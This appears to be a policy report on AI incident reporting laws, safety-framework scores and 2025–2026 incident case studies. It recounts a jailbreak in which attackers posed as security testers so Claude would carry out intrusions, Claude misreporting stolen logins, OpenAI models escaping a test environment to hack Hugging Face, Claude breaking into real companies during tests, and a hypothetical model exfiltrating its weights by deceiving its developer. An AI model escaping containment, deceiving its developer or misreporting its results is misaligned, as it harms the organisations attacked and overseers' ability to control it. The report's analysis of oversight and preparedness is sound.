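The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they are meeting these duties. That code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), sets the deadline for a first report on a serious incident according to what the model helped to cause.

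| Event | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company reports to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the EU, and to national authorities where applicable. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

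The first report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and what the company has done so far. The root-cause analysis can come later. This avoids a problem that the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which reports are unreliable because they are due before investigators have finished their work. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out, however, that the code's criteria for reporting a serious incident are unclear.

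The European Commission only recently gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls. Companies may comply with the act without following the code, and following the code doesn't prove that they have complied.

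### Federal law

No federal law had overridden the state laws by early December 2026, though Congress has considered it. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would override state laws for three years. In September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That bill might give developers stricter duties than they have now.

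Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. California and New York can each accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. Davis Polk found no such rule when it reviewed the RAISE Act.

### A theft discovered on a Monday

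Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, a large developer discovers that outsiders have copied the weights of its best model. The company follows the EU code, and both state laws apply to the model. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 20 January, it learns that the thieves have used the model to attack a hospital's computers, that the attack has injured a patient, and that more injuries look imminent. It resolves both incidents on 1 March. It owes the following reports, with deadlines counted in calendar days.

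| Deadline | Recipient | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 9 January | EU AI Office | First report on the theft |
| Thursday 21 January, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority | Warning of imminent danger, under both state laws |
| Saturday 23 January, 9 a.m. | New York Department of Financial Services | Incident report |
| Monday 25 January | EU AI Office | First report on the hospital attack |
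| Thursday 4 February | California Office of Emergency Services | Incident report |
| Saturday 6 February | EU AI Office | Update on the theft |
| Monday 22 February | EU AI Office | Update on the hospital attack |
| Friday 30 April | EU AI Office | Final reports |

If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU report on it would be due on 22 January. The company may be able to combine some of the EU reports if the two incidents count as similar.

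For the first 16 days, the company owes California and New York no incident report, even though criminals have one of the world's most capable models. Under both laws, stolen weights become a critical safety incident only after someone has died or been injured. Read literally, this definition also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger. If the company had learned on 19 January that the thieves were about to attack the hospital, the rule still wouldn't have required it to warn anyone. Most companies would surely call the police anyway.

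If the model had instead copied its own weights out by deceiving its developer, and that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, it would be a critical safety incident even without an injury. The company would have to report it to New York by 7 January and California by 19 January.

SB 53's whistleblower section contains a second definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that results only in property damage or loss. This definition affects which employees the law protects, not what the company must report.

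The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file these reports, argues for narrow definitions because too many minor reports could hide the important ones. It prefers voluntary sharing for near misses. The argument is reasonable for small anomalies but much less convincing for the theft of a leading model's weights, which should be rare and is plainly important.

### What the laws require a developer to hold in reserve

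The forum warns that a duty to report doesn't create the ability to respond. This also applies to the bodies that receive reports, which may have nobody able to act on them. The forum recommends that institutions build their capacity to respond alongside the reporting duties. In the example, the company has to prepare reports for several authorities, partly with the help of the engineers who are trying to contain the theft. Unless the company has spare staff, this leaves fewer people for the response.

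The deadlines do encourage some preparation. The EU report on the theft is due on a Saturday, and a company will struggle to meet such a deadline unless someone is on call. Samwald and colleagues also want companies to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because it is often scattered across the company and people may lose or overwrite it.

Their code is the only one of the three sets of rules that deals directly with staff. A company that follows it should have a security team to handle incidents and recover from breaches, or an alternative that achieves the same result. Its management must also oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing capacity to those responsible for systemic risk. These resources have to be appropriate to the risk, but the company doesn't have to keep any of them in reserve. A security team fully occupied with everyday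 work could meet the requirement.

The code requires companies to make someone responsible for managing the response to serious incidents. Under one suggested arrangement, an executive who also runs research or products manages the response, and another executive without such a role monitors the work. The first executive would know the model well but might also be the most reluctant to withdraw it.

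The code comes closest to a reserve of time in its rules on evaluations, which treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of systemic risk. If a model fails, the developer must fix the problem and reassess the risk before going ahead. The developer can reuse the parts of the first assessment that still hold, but repeating all the tests would add another four weeks to the time spent on repairs. The code doesn't require developers to include those weeks in the release schedule.

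A developer may do less work on a new model if it can show that the model is no more dangerous than an older one it has already found safe. If the older model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another comparison or do the work it skipped. This six-month period is the one explicit allowance for things going wrong, and it helps with less capable models but not with a new model at the frontier.

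The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) is stronger on possible failures. Companies must write scenarios for each systemic risk and record the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. OpenAI's framework includes a similar record. A developer may also have to reopen its risk assessment if its own model, or a similar one from a competitor, almost causes a serious incident. Its roadmap couldn't have scheduled that work in advance.

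Neither the state laws nor the code requires a developer to set aside money for recovery or compensation. New York will charge large developers part of the cost of administering the RAISE Act, but that money funds the regulator. Nuclear and banking regulators are much stricter about financial reserves.

Under the code, a company must restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary, but it doesn't have to show in advance that it can do so quickly or that customers will have an alternative. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen notes that it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and that legislators left this requirement out of SB 53.

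None of the three requires incident drills. The code calls for frequent red-teaming of a company's networks and physical access, which tests how well the company keeps attackers out but not how well it recovers from a breach. New York could go a little further without a new law, because the office that administers the RAISE Act can add reporting and publication requirements, including for plans and protocols. The office could require companies to disclose whether they have held a drill, though it probably could not require them to hold one.

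## What studies that score the plans have found

Until a regulator asks developers about their drills, outsiders depend mainly on researchers who compare the published plans. Two large studies gave the plans low scores. Neither was designed to measure readiness for an incident, so a few of their detailed findings are more useful here than the overall scores.

### How the studies work

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% if its treatment of the subject could hardly be improved. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do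 something.

The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. A developer will find that figure harder to dismiss than a comparison with nuclear power, because other AI companies have already published every provision behind it.

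The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. The July edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June and graded the companies in the areas they knew best. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic had the highest average at 2.66 and Mistral the lowest at 0.33, and no company did better than a C+.

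The experts could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit, so two experts could give different grades on the same facts. The institute also has a stake in some of what it measures. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an institute-organised call to prohibit developing superintelligence for now.

The two studies overlap because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when grading safety frameworks, though its own panel did the grading. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. They still disagree in places. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because they score only explicit commitments, and Google DeepMind's were vaguer. The institute, which also counts research and testing, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

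METR's comparison of the frameworks describes the elements they have in common but gives no scores. It shows what a typical framework contains, but not which developer is better prepared.

### Incident procedures on paper

Only one of the 65 criteria deals directly with escalation after an incident. For full marks, a framework must describe in detail what the company will do, including how it will reduce harm and share information. The table shows each company's score on this criterion, its overall score, and its score for promising to stop work when safeguards fall short.

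| Company | Overall | Escalation after an incident | Stopping if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 75% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 25% |
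| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% |

NVIDIA has the best score for escalation, though its overall score is below average. It promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Amazon got 25% for mentioning that it has procedures for escalating and fixing safety incidents, but it gave few details about them.

Anthropic received half marks for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the readiness commitment. Stelling and colleagues welcomed the commitment but took marks off because Anthropic promised to develop procedures without describing any it already had. In the policy, Anthropic mentioned pausing training and restricting access to a model. It said it would respond to a theft of weights or a severe jailbreak, but not how. It also didn't mention telling anyone outside the company during an incident.

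xAI's half marks are for a fuller description of its responses, which it weakened by making each step optional. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed it to notify law enforcement immediately. By August, the company had changed this to say that it "may" notify them, and its score fell.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, also got half marks. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose.

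The escalation criterion has little effect on the overall scores. It makes up a quarter of the marks for decision-making, which makes up a quarter of the marks for governance, which makes up a quarter of the total. A company that went from 0% to 100% on it would gain about 1.6 percentage points overall. Anthropic's first place is therefore weak evidence that it is the best prepared for an accident, and Cohere's last place is weak evidence that it is the worst prepared.

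NVIDIA's score can also be read more sceptically. Stelling and colleagues don't count NVIDIA among the five companies leading in model capabilities, and they suggest that companies outside that group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Even so, NVIDIA's promise, like Z.ai's survey answers from 2025, suggests that a company can safely disclose its drills.

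Another criterion comes closer to testing a safety roadmap. It covers assurance processes, which are ways of showing that a model won't cause harm through its own actions. A company gets credit for setting technical milestones and estimating when it will need to reach them, given how fast it expects its models to improve. No company scored above 25%, and four scored zero. Most frameworks therefore include too little scheduling detail to show whether there is any slack. None of the 65 criteria covers whether a company has set aside time or money for an incident.

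### What companies say they can do

The Future of Life Institute asked companies more directly. Its 2026 survey listed five parts of an emergency response and asked which of them each company had in place:

- the ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year
- the ability to tighten safeguards or switch off particular features worldwide, also tested in the past year
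- at least one full live drill in the past year
- a written plan with a threshold for starting the response, a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster
- 24-hour contacts at the relevant government agencies.

Five of the nine companies returned the survey. Z.ai ticked all five items, much as it had in 2025.

OpenAI ticked none of the options and wrote its own answer, which largely repeats what it told the institute in 2025 about its on-call staff and its ability to return to an earlier model. It also mentioned escalation thresholds and said it was still refining its playbooks. It didn't say whether it had held a drill or had a single named commander, or whom in government it would call.

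The first two items also covered whether the company's tests had included models used inside the company, which OpenAI's answer doesn't address. The omission matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from one of OpenAI's own test environments, where returning customers to an older version of ChatGPT would not have helped.

Anthropic referred the institute to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its compliance framework and its transparency hub. Two months before the survey went out, the company had removed the policy's promise to hold exercises, so the referral doesn't show whether it still holds them.

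The published responses include no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta. Elsewhere in the survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, while OpenAI said it was still putting its own framework into practice. Google DeepMind's statement is a good sign for whatever its framework covers, but Stelling and colleagues found no escalation procedure in version 3.0.

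If Z.ai's answers are accurate, it may have the most complete emergency arrangements of any company in the index. Yet it scored only 0.88 overall, largely because it does so little in other areas, and it isn't in SaferAI's study because it has never published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's panel credited it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". But a company can tick a box with little effort, and the institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

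The index also has a new indicator that records publicly reported major safety incidents and how each company responded. Some of the recorded responses were weak. In January 2026, for example, after people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others, including children, xAI first blamed its users. Eleven days later it announced technical restrictions on X, but investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

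DeepSeek's record is more mixed. Security researchers found that it had left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone. DeepSeek closed it within about half an hour of their warning, but it had no security contact, so the researchers had to send mass emails and guess at employees' LinkedIn profiles to reach the company.

These entries aren't a sound basis for ranking companies, because they mix proven failures with allegations in lawsuits, and a company with many more users will probably have more of both. A second indicator covers what companies promise about reporting serious incidents to governments and other developers, and whether they have done so. The panel graded only whole areas, so neither indicator has its own grade. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing, for example, also reflects its openness about the instructions it gives its models.

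### Planning to be wrong

A developer that thinks it has found all the important dangers has little reason to set anything aside for failure. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers write as if they have found them all. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but it represents only its authors' views. It reviews the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in early 2025, focusing on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's.

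They think a framework should lead to an estimate of the total risk a company is imposing on society, and to a halt if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. That estimate would have to include how likely the company is to overlook a dangerous ability, fail to detect one it was looking for, or find that it has no adequate safeguard. In their frameworks, companies instead list the dangers they could foresee and set a threshold for each, without saying how much risk might come from dangers not on the list.

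The thresholds have a related weakness. A developer promises to strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability, but it can only observe test results, which are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a test misses the ability, the company never applies the safeguards, and the plan still appears to be working. Collman and colleagues illustrate this by adding the missing qualifications to the companies' own sentences, so that Google DeepMind's safeguards apply to models that it *assesses* to be dangerous.

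According to these studies, mature industries assume they have probably missed something important. They try to catch it, and also to prevent a catastrophe if they don't catch it in time.

One of their examples came closer than anything else in the frameworks to a contingency reserve for a safety problem. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay before release, if necessary. None of the other four frameworks had anything similar, and Anthropic later dropped the promise. Stelling and colleagues also noticed the change and said that version 2.2 would have scored higher if Anthropic had kept the promise.

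SaferAI's scores support the argument on its central facts. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk before release. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, or showed in advance that its safeguards would be good enough to meet its own thresholds. But Meta scored 75% for its plans to incorporate new kinds of risk discovered after release. Anthropic's readiness commitment also allowed for safeguards failing, although it would have helped only once somebody had noticed the failure.

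The inference from these gaps to "unreasonable confidence" is weaker, because a company may leave out a probability when it has no idea what the number is. Collman and colleagues would presumably reply that a company's actions matter more than its state of mind, and that if it keeps building more capable models without an estimate, it is behaving as if the risk were acceptable. That seems right, but it is an objection to the decision to continue, which better documentation wouldn't resolve.

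They also suspect that the gaps are deliberate, because an honest estimate would frighten investors and politicians. Such incentives surely exist, but the documents can't show whether those incentives explain the gaps, because a shortage of good methods would leave much the same gaps.

Defenders of the frameworks would argue that nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe, and that a made-up figure could mislead people more than an admission of ignorance. Stelling and colleagues give this defence some support. They found that the best provisions on analysing risk would together score only 39%, compared with 75% for governance, and suggest that the methods for analysing risk may not exist yet. Collman and colleagues, however, argue that engineers should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and then improve it. Critics could then see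 what the company believes and challenge it.

A defender of the frameworks could add that they are public statements of principle, that companies revise them as they learn, and that the details belong in internal documents. Detailed promises can also create legal liability, as they do in California.

These are fair defences of a framework without probabilities, but they are much less convincing for one without incident procedures. A company doesn't need to know the chance of a catastrophe to name an incident commander, hold a drill or keep some engineers' time free. The less it trusts its estimates, the more useful these preparations are. Collman and colleagues believe that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but a reader can reject that belief and still accept their point about leaving room for mistakes.

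### What the scores miss

Many of the scored plans have since been replaced or revised. Anthropic has replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. In April 2026, Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 of its framework to 3.1, and Meta published a new document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The scored OpenAI and xAI frameworks were still in force in June, though OpenAI began changing its framework in August. All five documents that Collman and colleagues reviewed are out of date. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the figures in the table are best read as a record of what companies had promised in 2025.

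Under the same rules, Anthropic would probably now score lower on escalation, because version 3 of its policy has no readiness commitment. But that score may miss relevant material. Stelling and colleagues left out Anthropic's compliance framework, which now covers incident response, because they considered the older policy more comprehensive. OpenAI also outlines its response plan in a compliance document. As developers move these procedures out of their main frameworks, studies limited to those frameworks will underrate their incident response.

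A company's conduct may also be worse than its published promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. A company could instead do better than it promises, for example if it has a well-rehearsed plan that it keeps confidential. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that outsiders can't tell them apart without independent audits. They also checked only whether a framework describes a process, such as NVIDIA's drills, and did not assess how good the process is.

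### Response and recovery

Both studies found that developers have left themselves more freedom to continue when safety work falls behind. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. In SaferAI's study, no company scored above 50% for promising to stop when its safeguards fall short.

The studies also raise similar doubts about who could order a stop. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group reviews the risks, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without executives' agreement. In an emergency, that would leave the decision with the people who have the most to lose commercially from stopping.

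Companies have written much more about whether to release a model than about what to do if the release goes wrong. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies at least 50% for explaining how they make go or no-go decisions, with a median of about 63%. The median for escalation after an incident was 25%.

The studies themselves barely cover recovery. SaferAI's escalation criterion covers reducing harm and sharing information, and the institute's five survey items cover containment, coordination and practice. Neither study assesses how long a company would need to find the cause of an incident, repair the model and restore the service, or which safety work it would postpone in the meantime.

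## What happened when incidents came

Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long a response takes and what other work it delays. The companies have said a fair amount about how they discovered and stopped each incident, but much less about the time and resources the response took.

### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state backed the group. Its roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

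The attackers got round Claude's training by pretending to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80–90% of the practical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. But Claude sometimes reported obtaining logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

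Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign, but only after it had continued long enough to stand out. The company then took ten days to work out how far the operation reached. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where it thought that appropriate, and worked with the authorities. By the time it published its report in November, it had improved its filters for cyber misuse and was prototyping a system to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

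Anthropic was fairly well prepared for this misuse event. It already had a Threat Intelligence team whose everyday job is to investigate misuse, so it didn't have to assemble investigators from its research staff. The team also used Claude to help analyze the enormous amount of data. The engineers who improved the filters presumably had other work, but Anthropic doesn't mention any delay to it.

Anthropic had also foreseen something like this. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force at the time, listed a severe jailbreak among the incidents the company would prepare for, and posing as a security tester is one way to get around a model's safeguards. In August 2025 Anthropic had reported a case in which people directed the break-ins much more closely. It said it had expected these abilities to develop, but that the speed stood out. Its current roadmap includes a goal to automate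 the investigation of attacks, which suggests that the experience influenced its later plans.

Outsiders can't check much of this account. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't released the technical data that would let others fully confirm its findings. It was also still unclear which organisations the attackers had breached and how much data they took.

### Tests that reached real companies

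OpenAI took longer to learn that its own models had hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face reported that it was the target of a fully autonomous cyberattack. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was responsible, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. In a report the following month, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

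The recovery, including pauses in training and the delay to Astra, took much longer than five days. This is the only incident described here in which a developer has publicly acknowledged a large disruption to its other research.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* explains that the news also led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, according to Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic announced the results on 30 July, little more than a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

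The tests failed in different ways. Anthropic had unintentionally left open a path to the internet, and its models treated what they found there as part of the exercise. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape. Anthropic could prevent many repeats by checking for internet connections before each test. OpenAI needs a test environment that can contain a model that is trying to escape, which is a much harder engineering problem.

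These events were both accidents and failed evaluations, and they were more than near misses. An AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classifies the Anthropic breaches as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already happened.

Anthropic's check took days, but the April break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months. The company apparently had the people and the records to find it earlier, but no reason to look. A plan could easily have included a fixed date each month for rereading test records. The roadmap's goal on central records should help, but it isn't due until January 2027.

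McKerchar thinks the OpenAI breach was mainly a failure of containment, and that the cybersecurity principles companies have relied on for three decades still determine the outcome. He sees the same lessons in Anthropic's case. If he is right, developers can't say this kind of incident was too strange to plan for. Yet it wasn't among the three kinds Anthropic named in version 2.2 of its policy, and the company had dropped that list in February, shortly before the first break-in.

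Anthropic's response continued into the autumn. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, the company described what it had done about the incidents at the start of September and introduced a monitoring system for business customers. The system automatically looks for misuse without requiring Anthropic to retain customers' data.

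Anthropic's response to the breaches caused no visible delay to its roadmap. The company met its September security target and its red-teaming goal, and it didn't blame the breaches for its mixed results on alignment. So Anthropic either had some spare capacity or took people from work that outsiders can't see. This is some evidence against the claim that roadmaps have no slack, but it is weaker because Anthropic had already moved the September target back from May.

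### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup only a few months old, ran AI agents against Anthropic's systems under a programme that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. The agents got into internal business systems in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). They got in through ordinary office software from outside suppliers and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

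Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also told federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post investigation. The fix depended on the suppliers' engineers, whom Anthropic can't keep free for an emergency as it can its own staff.

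The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral argued in a draft report that the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology were severely mismatched to new methods of attack. It said weaknesses in everyday business software were enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations.

Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic account records but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It accused the startup of overstating the implications for national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing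 everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

Each side has an interest in its version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and to the US government, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Washington Post therefore asked Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that managing outside software is difficult for everyone, but that Anthropic could have done better.

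That verdict seems fair. The break-in exposed no model weights, though it may have revealed a good deal about Anthropic's unreleased models. It did no severe harm, and it counts as a serious incident only because it forced Anthropic to act at once.

Anthropic had planned for this incident more directly than for the others. The company had invited outsiders to attack it, and its monitoring and same-day response both worked at least in part. But it doesn't expect to finish most of its long list of security improvements until July 2027, eight months after Cathedral's disclosure.

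### Models that could do more than expected

A safety test that works as intended can disrupt a plan. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their systems. It didn't offer Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide until two months later, with safeguards that blocked certain cybersecurity requests.

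OpenAI took a similar approach in September, after its Astra model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It said it would soon release the model broadly but would initially limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Safety frameworks handle this kind of bad news better than any other. A company can keep part of its schedule by limiting the release. It still has to build the missing safeguards sooner than planned, but it has some control over the date.

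The announcement of 5 December 2026 was harder to plan for. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses have always existed. Withholding the models therefore doesn't remove the weaknesses, and another laboratory could find them too.

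The two companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, don't have the same weaknesses. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the developers haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei adds that Google also told the government its progress was faster than it expected, though to a lesser extent.

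A milder public warning had come in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

VandeHei reports that developers and the Trump administration had been discussing the larger problem privately since the summer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause cryptography research. It wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The companies' December statement doesn't mention a pause, and VandeHei says it is unclear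 whether all the developers agreed to one. The agency is also considering tighter restrictions, according to Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

Anthropic and OpenAI defend the research by arguing that slowing it wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. That time was fairly short. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, sooner than even the companies had expected. Eight technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

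The findings also disrupted the developers' own security plans. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Those two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

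Anthropic's main roadmap goal for security is due on 1 July 2027, so the security team will now have to work on both projects in the same six months. The migration is either a large item from the company's existing list of security improvements that has become urgent, or a second large project for the team. Either way, it could easily use up the slack in the schedule for the roadmap goal.

When Anthropic updated its roadmap on 19 October, none of the five goals mentioned cryptography, although the private discussions had begun months earlier. The company could hardly have announced a secret problem in a public schedule. This limits which incidents a developer can name in advance, and is a good argument for a general reserve. A developer can say publicly that it keeps 10% of its security team's time free without revealing what it expects to use the time for.

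### The order to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, it received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog the next day.

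The government used its powers over exports and cited national security. Anthropic said the letter it had to respond to gave no specific details of the concern. The suspension probably lasted at least a week, since *Anthropic Disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Directive* (Bordoloi, 2026), updated on 19 June, still described the models as suspended. Anthropic later restored both.

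Customers could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few were likely to depend on it yet. The same order six months later would have caused far more disruption, and customers who had built products around the model might have needed weeks to adapt them to another model and test them.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to collect sensitive information from many people to prepare for an order that might never come. Keeping an older model that everyone can use is an easier precaution, and it also helps with other kinds of incident.

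The order was a serious incident because it forced Anthropic to change its plans within hours, even though it was neither an accident nor a misuse event and Anthropic hadn't reported a failed evaluation. It also exposed a gap in how developers assign authority. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had settled which of its leaders could approve emergency safeguards, but in June the government made the decision. A rehearsed procedure for switching off a model and moving customers to another is useful whether the order comes from company leaders or the government.

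Staffing plans have a similar weakness. The order barred some of Anthropic's own employees from the two models because of their nationality. If those employees had included the people who knew a model best, the company would have lost their help when it needed to answer the government's concerns. An emergency roster needs deputies who could still work under such an order.

### What the incidents have in common

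In most of these cases, recovery took far longer than containment. Anthropic shut out Cathedral in a day and disabled Fable 5 soon after the order arrived, but OpenAI's recovery took weeks, and the cryptography work will have taken most of a year if both companies finish on time. A response plan that covers only the first day would leave out most of the work.

Warnings often came from outside the company. Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI took responsibility for it, and Anthropic discovered its own break-ins because a competitor had disclosed one. A developer therefore needs staff who take warnings from strangers seriously and check them against internal records. This takes little staff time, but someone has to be available to do it every day.

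The most useful preparations were general ones. Nobody formed Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team for that particular spying campaign, or kept the company's older models running in case of an export order. Planners therefore have less need to name exactly the right incident. Naming some incidents still helps, because it is hard to work out how many people to keep free, or to hold a drill, without an example.

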